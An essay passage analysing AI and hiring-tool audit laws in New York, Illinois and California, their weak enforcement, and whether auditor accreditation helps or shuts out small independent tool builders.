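In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered, and outsiders usually can't check that decision.

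The city did little to check compliance either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the department in charge had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

New York's law created a much smaller market for auditors than its wording suggested. The Illinois law defines who is covered more clearly, by computing power and revenue, and carries fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, but it covers only a handful of companies. A law covering thousands of smaller businesses would create more work for independents, but it would also be harder to enforce, as New York found.

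### Does accreditation shut small builders out?

Accreditation could exclude small builders even if no rule mentions their size. An annual fee, ten years of record-keeping and legal advice cost about the same for one person as for a firm with 50 clients. Liability may be a bigger obstacle. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less money than AI companies and could face lawsuits out of proportion to their fees, for example from a company whose share price fell after a critical report. A client may also insist on insurance that the law doesn't require. From 2029 it will be illegal for an unregistered person in California to sell a covered audit, so independent builders there can't avoid these costs by staying unregistered and charging less.

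Accreditation could help independent builders because more audits mean more auditors who need tools, and the builders of those tools don't have to be accredited themselves. A level 2 auditor has to confirm that customers receive the model it tested, and the statistical tests for model substitution check this. Level 4 would need tamper-evident logs and open-source software, mathematically proven correct, for tracing where records came from. Auditors in California will have to store reports for a decade, and a signed, time-stamped archive would help them show that nobody had altered one.

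Brundage and colleagues also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent checks on the auditors. These would include testing whether an audit report is detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work, and whether two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The unpaid benchmark researcher already does similar work, and it seems to suit a person working alone better than auditing a large company.

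Auditors may not buy independent builders' tools, since those Ojewale and colleagues interviewed often preferred to write their own. A firm that might face a lawsuit over its audit will also want proof that a signing tool is secure, so the builder still needs the security review that nobody has paid for. An accreditation body could help by testing tools once for all its auditors, but none of these schemes includes that so far.

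The effect on small builders therefore depends on the work they do. Accreditation will probably shut them out of leading audits of the largest developers, though few could have done those audits anyway. Accreditation is more likely to help builders whose tools fit into someone else's audit, but most of that demand is more than a year away. The Illinois audits start in 2028 and California's registration requirement in 2029, so a builder with six months of savings can't wait for either.

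Builders can still influence the California rules before then. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups on auditing standards and to consult auditors, start-ups and civil society groups. A builder could ask them to let small auditors share insurance, or to accept evidence from any tool that passes a published test, whoever made it.
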